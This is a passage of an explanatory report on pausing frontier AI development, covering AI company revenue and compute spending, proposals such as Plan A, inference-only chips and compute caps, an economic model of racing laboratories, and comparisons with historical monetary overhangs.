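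He wants governments to "build the brakes" now so that they can slow development if the evidence shows that they need to. If they wait, they may lose that ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance, examines which developments could make AI harder for governments to restrain later.

### How use pays for development

The revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, shows how quickly use can bring in money. The company says its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It later reported about $9 billion at the end of that year and more than $30 billion in April 2026 (collected in Willison, 2026). In May, it announced that the figure had passed $47 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

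Companies usually annualize revenue by multiplying the latest month by twelve, which makes a fast-growing business look larger. The quarterly accounts are broadly consistent with the annualized figures here. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports revenue of $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion and $46 billion when multiplied by four.

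Much of this money goes into computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. That spending grew almost fourfold while revenue grew fourteenfold. In early 2025 the compute bill was two and a half times sales, so investors covered most of it. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 48 per cent of sales and the company made an operating profit, so customers were now paying for the chips, including those that trained the next models.

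Expected use also attracts investment. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion, partly to expand its computing power. Three memory chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, joined the round as partners, and Amazon, which sells Anthropic computing power, contributed $5 billion. All four firms gain if demand from Anthropic's customers grows. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes fundraising on a similar scale elsewhere, including Meta's plan to sell up to $95 billion of shares and a $40 billion deal by SpaceX to lease AI chips and servers.

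Companies buy long-lasting equipment based on forecasts of use, and this spending can run far ahead of current sales. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of the agreements depend on conditions, so the final bill could be lower. The total is about twelve times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending. A company with these commitments has a strong reason to keep finding new uses for its models and to keep making models that attract new uses.

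User data and talent probably contribute to development as well, but they are harder to measure. Alfred Lin, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, said when Anthropic announced its funding that Claude "is learning how businesses actually operate". Lin was praising his own investment, and his remark doesn't show that Anthropic trains models on its customers' files. Even without training on those files, a developer can see which tasks customers pay for and hear about the ones its models get wrong. Revenue also pays for researchers, and a successful company attracts them. The flow of people into the field probably takes longer to reverse than spending does. One critic of the forum post thought a pause would put people off entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

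Use also funds safety work, which weakens the case against use. Anthropic said it would spend some of the money it raised in May on safety research, and it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

### If only the largest training runs stop

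Commenters on the forum post raised the best objection to this case, which is that the pause governments are most likely to agree on would stop only the largest training runs, and most other work would continue. Robots could also add to demand for chips even if models stopped improving. The post's claim that a pause reduces demand for every input then looks much too strong.

Anthropic's figures give this objection some support. Customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, and the company still struggles to get enough computing power. If it stopped its largest training runs, it could use many of the chips to serve those customers. It would also have plenty of money to restart the runs, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand.

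One reply is that customers want new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. This suggests that much of the company's growth depends on new releases, although a halt would not necessarily cost it 80 per cent of its revenue, since customers who move to each new model might otherwise have stayed with the old one. Investors pay for growth, and when quarterly growth slowed from about 147 per cent to 45 per cent in the third quarter, some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of hearing the details. Falling technology shares and higher borrowing costs may explain part of the cut. A pause that stopped all new releases would probably hit investment harder, but if the rule covered only the largest training runs, developers could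 still release models from smaller ones.

Those smaller runs also make the eventual jump smaller. The 32,000-fold estimate includes a factor of 64 for better algorithms, which assumes that developers can't use the improvements until the pause ends. Under a fixed limit of 1e26 FLOP, they can use each improvement immediately in a new model of the permitted size. Once the limit ends, only the growth in hardware and spending contributes to the jump. That growth is 512-fold (64 × 8) using the commenter's figures, or 64-fold (8 × 8) at the actual pace of chip releases. Some improvements may work only in larger models, which would raise these figures somewhat.

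By the same arithmetic, a fixed limit delays dangerous models less than it seems to. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, models under the limit improve over three years as if they had used 23 times as much compute. Carlsmith suggests that a restraint regime could tighten its compute limits over time to allow for this. To hold ability constant at that rate, a limit of 1e26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4.4e24 FLOP after three years. Tightening the limit would delay dangerous models for longer, but unused improvements in algorithms would accumulate, and ability would jump further when the restraint ended.

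| Pause | What keeps growing | Which side has the better case |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops training | Nearly everything, at its rivals | Neither: little delay and little extra reserve |
| All developers stop their largest runs | Chips, algorithms and use of existing models | Those who fear a jump, though much of the improvement in algorithms comes into use along the way |
| All developers stop training and releasing new models | Chips for existing models, and some research | Depends on how far investment falls |
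| Chipmakers stop making advanced chips | Algorithms | Those who fear development, for as long as hardware limits progress |
| Training, research on algorithms and chipmaking all stop | Mainly secret work | Those who fear development |

The effect of a pause also depends on its length. Existing commitments might sustain spending on chip research for a few years, but some purchases of computing power could fall sooner. Anthropic, for example, pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips and, from early 2027, can leave the agreement with 90 days' notice. In a one-year pause, most existing plans would go ahead, so the reserve would grow at close to its normal rate, but only for a year. A ten-year pause would reduce demand much more, although Carlsmith doubts that anyone could restrain research on algorithms for that long. He would prefer that developers pass a new safety test before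 each increase in capability, rather than stop everything once and later let it all resume. Developers would then draw on the reserve one step at a time.

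## The case for using existing models while halting new ones

The same companies run finished AI models and build stronger ones on the same chips, but these are separate activities, so some people would let today's models spread as fast as demand allows and hold back only their successors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode for a general audience, points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before. Businesses would keep finding uses for them, and the presenter thinks the world has "barely scratched the surface".

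Supporters of this position agree with those who fear idle capability that society should learn to use the models it already has, and with those who fear development that the next models are the dangerous ones. Under their plans, society would use more of what existing models can do, but the gap between the models that have been trained and those that could be trained would grow. Supporters therefore have to explain what would stop somebody from closing that gap suddenly.

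### Three plans

The longest of the plans is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group makes forecasts, but it calls this scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Much of Plan A concerns chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, lists the rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove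 that they are running the code they claim to run, so neither country would need to trust the other. According to the post, the rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent and are comparable to those American pharmacies follow for addictive medicines.

Plan A lets training continue, in the open and much more slowly, while the "hardwired pause" would stop it at the leading developers for about ten years. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed the pause in a working paper in early October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it in an interview with Nautilus and in a newspaper column, written with the economist Barry Eichengreen, that Mint carried. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and instead produce "inference-only" chips, which can run existing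 ones. The proposal described in the column includes "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has the mildest plan. In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposed that the government first specify when automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of AI researchers) becomes likely to pose severe risks. The government would then give companies that cross such a threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

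Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they want only measures that are cheap or useful even if the danger never appears, and that don't hold back existing AI or put careful laboratories at a disadvantage. Most of the 23 recommendations are for preparation. One, in the full IFP report, is for Congress to give the government's centre for AI standards at least $84 million a year. The plan is also meant to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time and partly to strengthen America's position in negotiations.

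The plans also differ in when they would begin. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that AI research should pause as soon as possible, while governments negotiate (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland is replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

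### Redirectable compute

The main objection to all these plans is that chips running existing models for customers today could be training a new model next month. Customers' payments also fund more of this redirectable compute, so a policy that encourages people to use existing models may increase the number of chips available for a later jump in capability.

Larsen and Dean, two of Plan A's authors, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that AI companies publish audited accounts of how their chips are used, then move compute away from research on stronger models. In their illustration, such research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Idle compute (spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service) stays at 7 per cent.

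Before the change, a company that moved every chip serving customers to research could raise research's share of its compute from 64 to 83 per cent, a factor of 1.3. After the change, it could raise that share from 19 to 70 per cent, a factor of 3.7. The overhang therefore grows from 0.11 to 0.57 orders of magnitude, although no additional chip is idle.

Larsen and Dean present their proposal as a way to gain time. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough. They say governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, begins with a blunter stopgap, a temporary ban on improving the most advanced models. One way to enforce the ban would be to make companies use all their compute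 for inference. That would be relatively simple, but companies could return all those chips to training as soon as the rule lapsed.

Use is also hard to separate from development. A company can train new models on its customers' conversations, and in their illustration Larsen and Dean set aside a small part of customer service for this. AI agents that write code for the next model also run inference, so a rule that only required inference would allow them to continue. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that basic auditing would not withstand the pressure to cheat in a real slowdown, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

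*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a separate compute limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Without such a limit, a developer could keep improving an old model and claim never to have trained a new one. The treaty covers any cluster with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

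A forum post called *AI breakout time* borrows a useful way to compare these rules from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In that deal, breakout time was how long Iran would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb if it stopped complying. For a pause in AI, it would be how long a government or company would need to resume training. When the chips are already installed, powered and networked, that time is probably short.

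### What an inference-only chip can do

The hardwired pause is meant to lengthen the breakout time by changing the chips. To run a model, a chip only has to read the model's weights and calculate an answer. In training, chips also have to work out how every weight should change and store the new values. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training happens in a long series of steps, and that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can start. Training therefore needs very fast connections among tens of thousands of chips.

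Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, report that writing out an answer takes a lot of memory but so little arithmetic that a graphics chip's calculating units are more than 90 per cent idle. A designer could therefore leave out many of those units and still have a chip that serves customers well.

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and could be designed to run only models that had passed safety tests. Neither people nor AIs could use even large numbers of these chips to train a new frontier model efficiently. But the chips could run many copies of an existing model, and would not prevent those copies from working on better algorithms.

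The most extreme design builds one model's weights into the circuits. The article *Hardwired* describes the first product of Taalas, a Toronto company that did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Taalas claims that its card generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. AMD has since bought the company, and Google has been working on a chip with parts of its Gemini model's architecture built in, according to Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck*.

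Building a large model into a chip costs much more than building in a small one. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that the straightforward method would need more than $6 billion of photomasks, the stencils used to print chips, for a model with 120 billion parameters. The paper proposes a cheaper method. Few companies want a chip that can run only one model when a better model will be out within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note that a pause would make such chips more attractive because the models would stop going out of date.

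A model fixed in a chip has its own safety problems. *AI baked into silicon* points out that the manufacturer can't correct a flaw, record what people do with the model or withdraw their access. The model also isn't completely fixed. The Taalas chip has some memory for adjusting the weights, which somebody might use to remove safeguards.

Chips that specialise in inference offer weaker protection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), people could probably convert some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort. Others may already be unsuitable for training because they carry out operations in a rigid order. Manufacturers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training, which might take one to four years, and many people would then try to get around the restrictions.

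### Phasing out the old chips

Until enough new chips exist, the world would keep using training-capable ones. Fithian proposes finding and registering the vast majority of them, checking that they are not being used to train models, and retiring them as replacements arrive. He expects most to be easy to find, because manufacturing, sales and tax deductions leave records of expensive equipment.

He also argues that inspectors don't need to catch small violations. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need even more, and would have to pretend all that time that the chips were doing something else. He says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

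The tools for checking what a chip is doing are still under development, though, and the pause would depend on them most in its first years. *The Closing Window* argues that new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. The hardwired pause would work well for new production, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines and one German company makes their mirrors. It would work less well for chips already in warehouses and data centres, and the Mint column acknowledges that the pause might not last without a thorough census of them.

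### Whether it could last ten years

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At past rates, training would become efficient enough to threaten the pause well before then. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, the rate Carlsmith uses, a model as good as Astra would take about three chips to train after ten years, instead of 100,000. With a halving every 14 months, the slow end of that estimate, it would take about 260.

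Inspectors would care more about models well beyond Astra. Suppose the aim is to prevent training runs equivalent to 100 times Astra's. Such a run would still need 100,000 old chips after ten years only if algorithmic efficiency improved no more than 100-fold in that time, meaning the compute required halved no faster than every 18 months. That is less than half the past rate of algorithmic progress.

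The pause might slow research on algorithms by leaving too few chips for experiments, and it is doubtful anyway that a halving every eight months could continue for 15 halvings. But existing models could still help with the research, on chips designed to run them cheaply. The ten-year figure is therefore plausible only if the pause slows research on algorithms as well as training, and its authors say much less about how to slow that research than about how to control chips.

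*The Closing Window* lists further developments that could defeat controls on hardware. Developers might learn to train one model across many small sites. More speculatively, somebody might find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. Existing models may also become more capable when they use more computation on each question, and inference-only chips are built to supply that computation.

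Some existing models may already be too dangerous to spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on training and limits on inference as separate powers, and notes that limits on training are less relevant once somebody has trained a dangerous system. According to the 80,000 Hours episode, testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the episode's own suggestion that people can keep using today's models while new ones are on hold. The approved-models feature of Holliday's chips would help if regulators were willing to reject a model already in use.

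The hardwired pause also requires both the United States and China to want it, if each can verify that the other has stopped. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower determined to continue, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement. Holliday suspects political will is the hardest part. He adds that a serious AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could quickly change what politicians consider reasonable.

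### How much redirected chips would speed up research

An economic model from November 2026 helps to estimate how much a developer would gain by redirecting its chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that divide their compute among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Progress follows this equation:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

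K is the laboratory's installed compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for research on stronger models. F measures capability from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold between those points because better models help with the research. The exponent of 0.5, called the elasticity, means that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumed the growth rate and the elasticity instead of estimating them from data.

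Suppose a laboratory spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety, 20 per cent on research and 75 per cent on customers. It then raises research to 80 per cent and leaves 15 per cent for customers. This quadruples its research compute, which two doublings of its fleet would have done within a year anyway, but only doubles the pace of research. By cutting off most of its customers, the laboratory gains a year's hardware growth overnight, which is a large gain but far from an explosion.

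The same assumptions make moderate restraint less effective. In Gan's model, a laboratory that spends half its compute on research takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and one that spends a quarter takes 22.1 months. By the same formula, a 15 per cent share gives about 25 months, a delay of about seven months. That is less than the one-year delay Larsen and Dean expect from their cap, although they measure from January 2027 rather than from a particular level of capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect.

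A complete halt has a larger effect on what follows, because Gan's fleet keeps growing whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory stops capability research for a year at F = 0 and then returns to a 50 per cent share, it has four times the compute. The equation gives 11.2 months from then to reach F = 1 instead of 18, so the one-year halt delays F = 1 by only about five months. After a three-year halt, reaching F = 1 takes just 3.6 months, though it still happens nearly 22 months later than it would have without the halt.

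On these assumptions, the rebound does not cancel the delay, as *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues, but a long pause does leave much less time with nearly dangerous models, as the post's critics argue. Which effect matters more depends on how valuable safety research is at different times. In Gan's calibration, a month of research is worth the same at every level of capability, and a year of it cuts the later danger to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Someone who believes that only work on nearly dangerous models is useful would reject the assumption of equal value and so expect much less benefit from the halt.

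### Why one laboratory can't do it alone

Gan mainly models competition between three laboratories that race for a commercial prize, each bearing only part of the risk that its speed creates. They spend half their compute on research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, an input taken from the AI Futures Project. If a common rule sets the research share that is best for all three, the share falls to 0.06 per cent, the process takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the rule allows 0.72 per cent for research and the risk falls to 3.8 per cent.

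Under the stricter of these rules, almost 95 per cent of the compute serves customers, which is close to what the advocates of using existing models want. Yet the laboratories still reach F = 1 in under six years. By then the fleet is about 2,900 times its original size, so 0.06 per cent of it is more than the entire original fleet. As long as the fleet keeps growing, a limit on the share of compute spent on research slows development but does not halt it. A rule meant to halt development would have to limit the amount of compute spent on research.

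If only one laboratory follows the rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 per cent to 35 and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

Gan leaves revenue out of the laboratories' objectives and assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate. The model therefore can't show whether serving more customers would pay for a larger fleet, or whether a pause would discourage investment. Both effects could be large.

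### Who could restart

Nobody has tried any of these plans, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from their designs. The hardwired pause has two rows because it would be much easier to reverse at the beginning than at the end. Even at the end, the factories that make inference-only chips would still exist, and a government that controlled them could again order chips that can train models.

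| Plan | What happens to the chips | Who could restart | How sudden the end would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Governments register and inspect them, and either the United States or China can halt them; training continues in the open | A government that disabled the other's means of halting its chips | Fast, but with less in reserve because training never stopped |
| Hardwired pause, early years | Owners register training-capable chips, and inspectors check that they run only existing models | Any government or large company with enough old chips | Fast, since the chips need only new instructions |
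| Hardwired pause, later years | Inference-only chips replace the old ones | A government that controls chip factories, or a secret project with hidden chips and much better algorithms | Slow for a government, which must first make and install new chips; possibly sudden for a secret project |
| IFP plan | Companies keep them, but past a risk threshold have incentives to move them from the riskiest research to safety and wider use | Any company that gave up the incentives | Fast, though only for the research that companies had cut back |
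| Larsen and Dean's cap | Companies move them from research to customers and safety, and auditors check | Any company once the cap ended | Fast: 3.7 times the research compute in their illustration, plus any growth in the fleet |

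## What monetary economics says about idle stocks

A government that ends a pause in AI releases the capability that built up during the pause. Governments have faced a similar problem with money, because in wars and under central planning people accumulated savings they couldn't spend, and someone later had to decide how to release them. Economists recorded what happened, and their records provide evidence about idle stocks that isn't yet available for AI. The economists cited here wrote only about money, so every comparison with chips and models is this report's inference from their work.

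### The equation of exchange

Economists connect the amount of money in a country to what people do with it through the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the stock of money and V is its velocity, the number of times a year people spend an average unit of it. P is the average price of goods and services, and Y is the quantity the country produces. Both sides equal total spending in a year. The equation is true by definition because economists calculate V from the other three quantities. It yields predictions only when combined with an assumption, such as a constant V.

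Suppose an island has 100 coins and bakes 500 loaves a year, which sell for one coin each. People spend each coin five times a year, so the velocity of money is five and 100 × 5 = 1 × 500. Over several years the government mints another 300 coins, and the islanders store 300 coins in jars. The stock of money has quadrupled, but velocity has fallen to 1.25 and a loaf still costs one coin. Then the islanders empty the jars and spend all 400 coins at the old rate. Spending rises to 2,000 coins a year, but the bakers still can't bake more than 500 loaves, so a loaf now costs four coins. This price rise could happen within days because it doesn't require minting any new coins.

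Training compute is likewise the number of installed chips multiplied by the share of their time that goes to training. The number of chips takes years to change much, but their owners can change the share very quickly.

### Measuring a monetary overhang

Many European countries were in the island's position in 1945. Their governments had paid for the war partly by creating money, and had frozen prices and rationed goods. People earned wages but could buy little with them. *Monetary Overhang and Reforms in the 1940s* (Dornbusch and Wolf, 1990; reprinted in Análise Econômica, 1991) calls the result a monetary overhang, which is money that people hold involuntarily and would try to spend if there were more to buy.

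One way to measure the overhang is to calculate how much money people would need for today's spending if velocity were the same as in a calmer period. The Dutch government did this after the war. The last column of the table shows the results of this method for four countries, based on the velocities that Dornbusch and Wolf report.

| Country | Velocity in 1937 | Just before reform | Just after reform | In 1949 | Money held / money needed |
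|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.52 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 2.8 |
| Czechoslovakia | 0.74 | 0.32 | 9.44 | 1.83 | 2.3 |
| Netherlands | 1.98 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.95 | 5.2 |
| West Germany | 3.73 | 0.18 | 21.29 | 4.22 | 20.7 |

On this measure, West Germans held about 21 times as much money as they needed in 1948. That is an overhang of 1.3 orders of magnitude, on the same scale as the overhangs in compute. Velocity rose more than a hundredfold when the reform came. Part of that increase is arithmetic, since the reform cancelled most of the money, and part came from people switching from barter back to money.

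The method is rough because it leaves out the black market, where people were already spending some of the money at much higher prices, and assumes that any money beyond the usual amount is unwanted. *Forced Savings and Repressed Inflation in the Soviet Union* objects that Soviet citizens stored most of their wealth as money, so a rise in money relative to income could be voluntary saving. To find the overhang, a researcher first has to estimate how much people wanted to save. A count of idle chips has the same weakness, because data centres keep some spare machines for busy hours and breakdowns.

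### Russia frees its prices

In the late 1980s the Soviet government let state enterprises set wages more freely but kept control of most prices. In *Prospects for Russia's Economic Reforms*, Lipton and Sachs (1992) calculate that the average industrial wage would have bought 79 per cent more at official prices in December 1991 than in 1985. The shops had little more to sell, so people queued longer, paid black-market prices or saved. Household deposits rose from 232 billion roubles at the start of 1986 to 407 billion at the start of 1991, according to Zhukov's *Monetary Aspects of Russian Transition*. One estimate that Zhukov reproduces puts consumer inflation in 1989 at 17.5 per cent, of which only 2.1 percentage points appeared as higher prices. Most of the rest was "repressed inflation", which people experienced as shortages.

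Russia freed about 90 per cent of retail prices on 2 January 1992. *Russian Federation* (Wolf, Berengaut and colleagues, 1992), a review by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that prices had risen to three and a half times their December level by the end of the month and rose another 38 per cent in February. Some sellers raised prices ten or twenty times in the first days and then had to cut them because hardly anyone was buying. A year earlier, the IMF and others had calculated that a 45 per cent rise would be enough to clear the overhang.

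Lipton and Sachs, who were advising the Russian government and supported the reform, write that the overhang was gone within three months and that goods were returning to the shops. By their figures, the stock of money fell from 59.8 per cent of annual output at the end of 1991 to 14.8 per cent in July 1992, so velocity rose from about 1.7 to 6.8 in seven months.

The release of old savings explains only part of the rise in prices, because the stock of money also roughly tripled over those seven months. By the equation of exchange, a tripling of money and a quadrupling of velocity raise spending twelvefold. In one official index, retail prices in July were eleven times their December level. The two figures are closer than one would expect, given that output was falling and that Zhukov calls the quality of Russian statistics "unprecedentedly low". But they suggest that without any new money,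 prices would have risen perhaps fourfold instead of elevenfold. Even the fourfold rise may overstate the effect of the overhang, since people also spend faster when they expect prices to rise.

The new money also explains why inflation didn't stop once the savings were spent. The government had expected monthly inflation of 5 to 10 per cent from April, but in October it was about 23 per cent on the same official index. Dornbusch and Wolf had warned that removing an overhang deals only with the stock, and that a government also has to stop the flow that created it, usually a budget deficit. In AI, the stock is the reserve that a pause leaves behind, and the flow is the output of the chip factories.

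### American banks after 2008

Banks in the United States keep money called reserves, mostly in accounts at the central bank, the Federal Reserve. Before the financial crisis they held about $40 billion, almost exactly what regulations required. By January 2009 they held more than $900 billion, nearly all of it above the requirement, according to *Why Are Banks Holding So Many Excess Reserves?* (Keister and McAndrews, 2009). The Federal Reserve had created this money by lending to banks and other firms during the crisis.

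Several economists expected inflation. Allan Meltzer wrote that the reserves would "surely bring on severe inflation if allowed to remain". Martin Feldstein thought banks would turn them into loans once the economy recovered. The reserves kept growing for years, but American consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent a year on average in the 2010s. High inflation came only in 2021, after a pandemic, new money creation and a great deal of government spending, so it is weak evidence that the warnings from 2009 were right.

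Keister and McAndrews had argued in July 2009 that the reserves need not cause inflation. They worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and were defending their own institution's policy, but the following decade was consistent with their argument. It rests on the interest that the Federal Reserve has paid banks on their reserves since October 2008. If the Federal Reserve pays 1 per cent, a bank has no reason to make a loan that would earn 0.8 per cent. If lending grows too fast, the Federal Reserve can raise the rate to 2 per cent, and banks will turn down more loans while holding the same amount of reserves.

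Demand for loans was also weak. In a slump, firms see few investments that would earn enough to repay a loan, so banks have fewer good borrowers. New rules after the crisis gave banks another reason to hold money they could access quickly.

The figure for excess reserves was also a poor guide to how much banks were lending. When a bank makes a loan and the borrower spends it, the reserves move to another bank, and total reserves stay the same. In an example from Keister and McAndrews, two banks raise their lending from $180 before the crisis to $200, while the central bank raises total reserves from $20 to $100. The banks end up with $74 of excess reserves even though they are lending more.

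### Force, choice and unmet demand

The Russians held money because they couldn't buy what they wanted, and they spent it as soon as the government lifted the controls. American banks held reserves because, at the interest on offer, they had no better use for them, and those reserves caused no comparable burst of spending. Whether a stock's owners are waiting for a chance to use it seems to matter more than its size.

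Two cases are not much evidence, and these differ in other ways. A household can spend roubles in a shop, whereas reserves circulate only among banks. Russia was also creating new money for most of 1992. Western Europe after 1945 is a closer comparison, because many countries started with controlled prices and unwanted money. Italy cancelled none of this money, and its prices doubled between 1945 and 1949. France froze some but gave nearly all of it back, and its prices rose fivefold. In the Netherlands, where a reform blocked bank accounts, prices rose by 23 per cent.

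The United Kingdom had no currency reform either, but prices there rose only 18 per cent over the same four years. The British government kept rationing and price controls long after the war and removed them gradually, lifting the last in the 1950s. Holding money back by force therefore doesn't have to end in a jump in prices, provided the government can maintain the controls and lifts them slowly.

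Chips under a training cap are much like Russian savings in 1991. Laboratories that want to train larger models have the hardware and the money, and only the cap stops them. The chips needn't be idle, since they can serve customers in the meantime, just as Russians could spend some of their roubles on the black market. The effect of ending the cap depends on how many laboratories would start a larger run that week. If they had lost interest, perhaps because smaller models were good enough for their customers, little would happen.

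Chips without customers look more like bank reserves, because no rule stops anyone from using them. But they are less likely to stay idle than reserves were after October 2008, because an idle chip earns its owner no interest and still costs money. Keister and McAndrews note that a bank earning nothing on its reserves will lend them at any positive rate, and a company with idle chips should likewise rent them out for anything above the cost of running them. A newcomer with an unusual idea could then get a lot of computing power cheaply. If Byrnes is right that someone will discover a far more efficient algorithm, demand for these chips would appear suddenly, and nobody could keep them switched off by paying their owners slightly more interest, as a central bank can do with reserves.

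A model that its developer withholds from the public is harder to classify. The developer holds it back by choice, but there may be unmet demand from customers eager to pay for it. The reasons for withholding it can also disappear. If a rival releases a similar model, withholding does little to protect the public and loses the developer sales. A government ban on release would make the situation more like Russia's, particularly if the developer had already prepared the product and had enough chips to serve it, because it could then release the model very soon after the ban ended.

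### Cancelling, releasing slowly and paying to hold

Dornbusch and Wolf list seven ways to remove a monetary overhang. They doubt that the gentle ones, such as producing more goods, running budget surpluses and persuading people to save more, could remove more than a small overhang. In practice, governments have to choose between letting prices rise and reducing the money that people can spend.

West Germany reduced the amount of money. On 20 June 1948, the American, British and French occupation authorities replaced the old currency with the Deutsche Mark. Each person received a small allowance of new money, and wages stayed at the same number of marks. Bank depositors received 10 new marks for every 100 old ones, but half of the new marks were blocked. The authorities later cancelled 70 per cent of the blocked money, released 20 per cent and kept the last 10 per cent for investment accounts,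 which left depositors with 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones.

Shops began selling hoarded goods the next day. Just before the reform, butter cost 195 times its official price on the black market, and by the end of June it cost about four times the official price. Industrial output rose by more than half in five months, though some of the increase may have been production that firms had previously kept off the books. The cut was slightly too small. The rough measure of the overhang implies that people needed only about 4.8 of every 100 marks, and the cost of living rose about 10 per cent between July and December.

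The equivalent for AI is to retire chips, as the hardwired pause would do. A government could destroy them or lock them away under inspection, much as the German authorities blocked accounts. If it locks them away, it can release them if research shows that larger training runs are safe, or destroy them later if not. But Dornbusch and Wolf point out that people still treat blocked money as theirs and spend more of their free money because of it, so a government has to block more than it would have to cancel. Companies that expected their chips back would probably also keep their training teams together and their data centres ready. Political support for the two options may also differ, since nearly all the governments that ended up cancelling money in the 1940s were not democratically elected, while most democracies chose to block it.

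Cancelling an existing stock achieves little if new supply keeps arriving. Austria's first reform, in 1945, failed because the government kept printing money to cover its deficit. West Germany, by contrast, was legally required to balance its budget. Retiring old chips while factories kept making similar new ones would repeat Austria's mistake, so the proposal to change what the factories produce matters at least as much as the plan to retire old hardware.

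A half-hearted attempt to remove excess money can be worse than none. In early 1991 the Soviet government suddenly withdrew large banknotes, removing about 3 per cent of the money supply, and then agreed to compensate people for most of their losses. Lipton and Sachs judge that this broke a basic promise to the public and achieved very little. People can also defeat a measure before it starts if they expect it. In the last week before the German reform, the black-market price of a cigarette rose from 5 marks to 50 as people hurried to get rid of money. A company that expected to lose its chips next year would have a similar reason to train the largest model it could before then.

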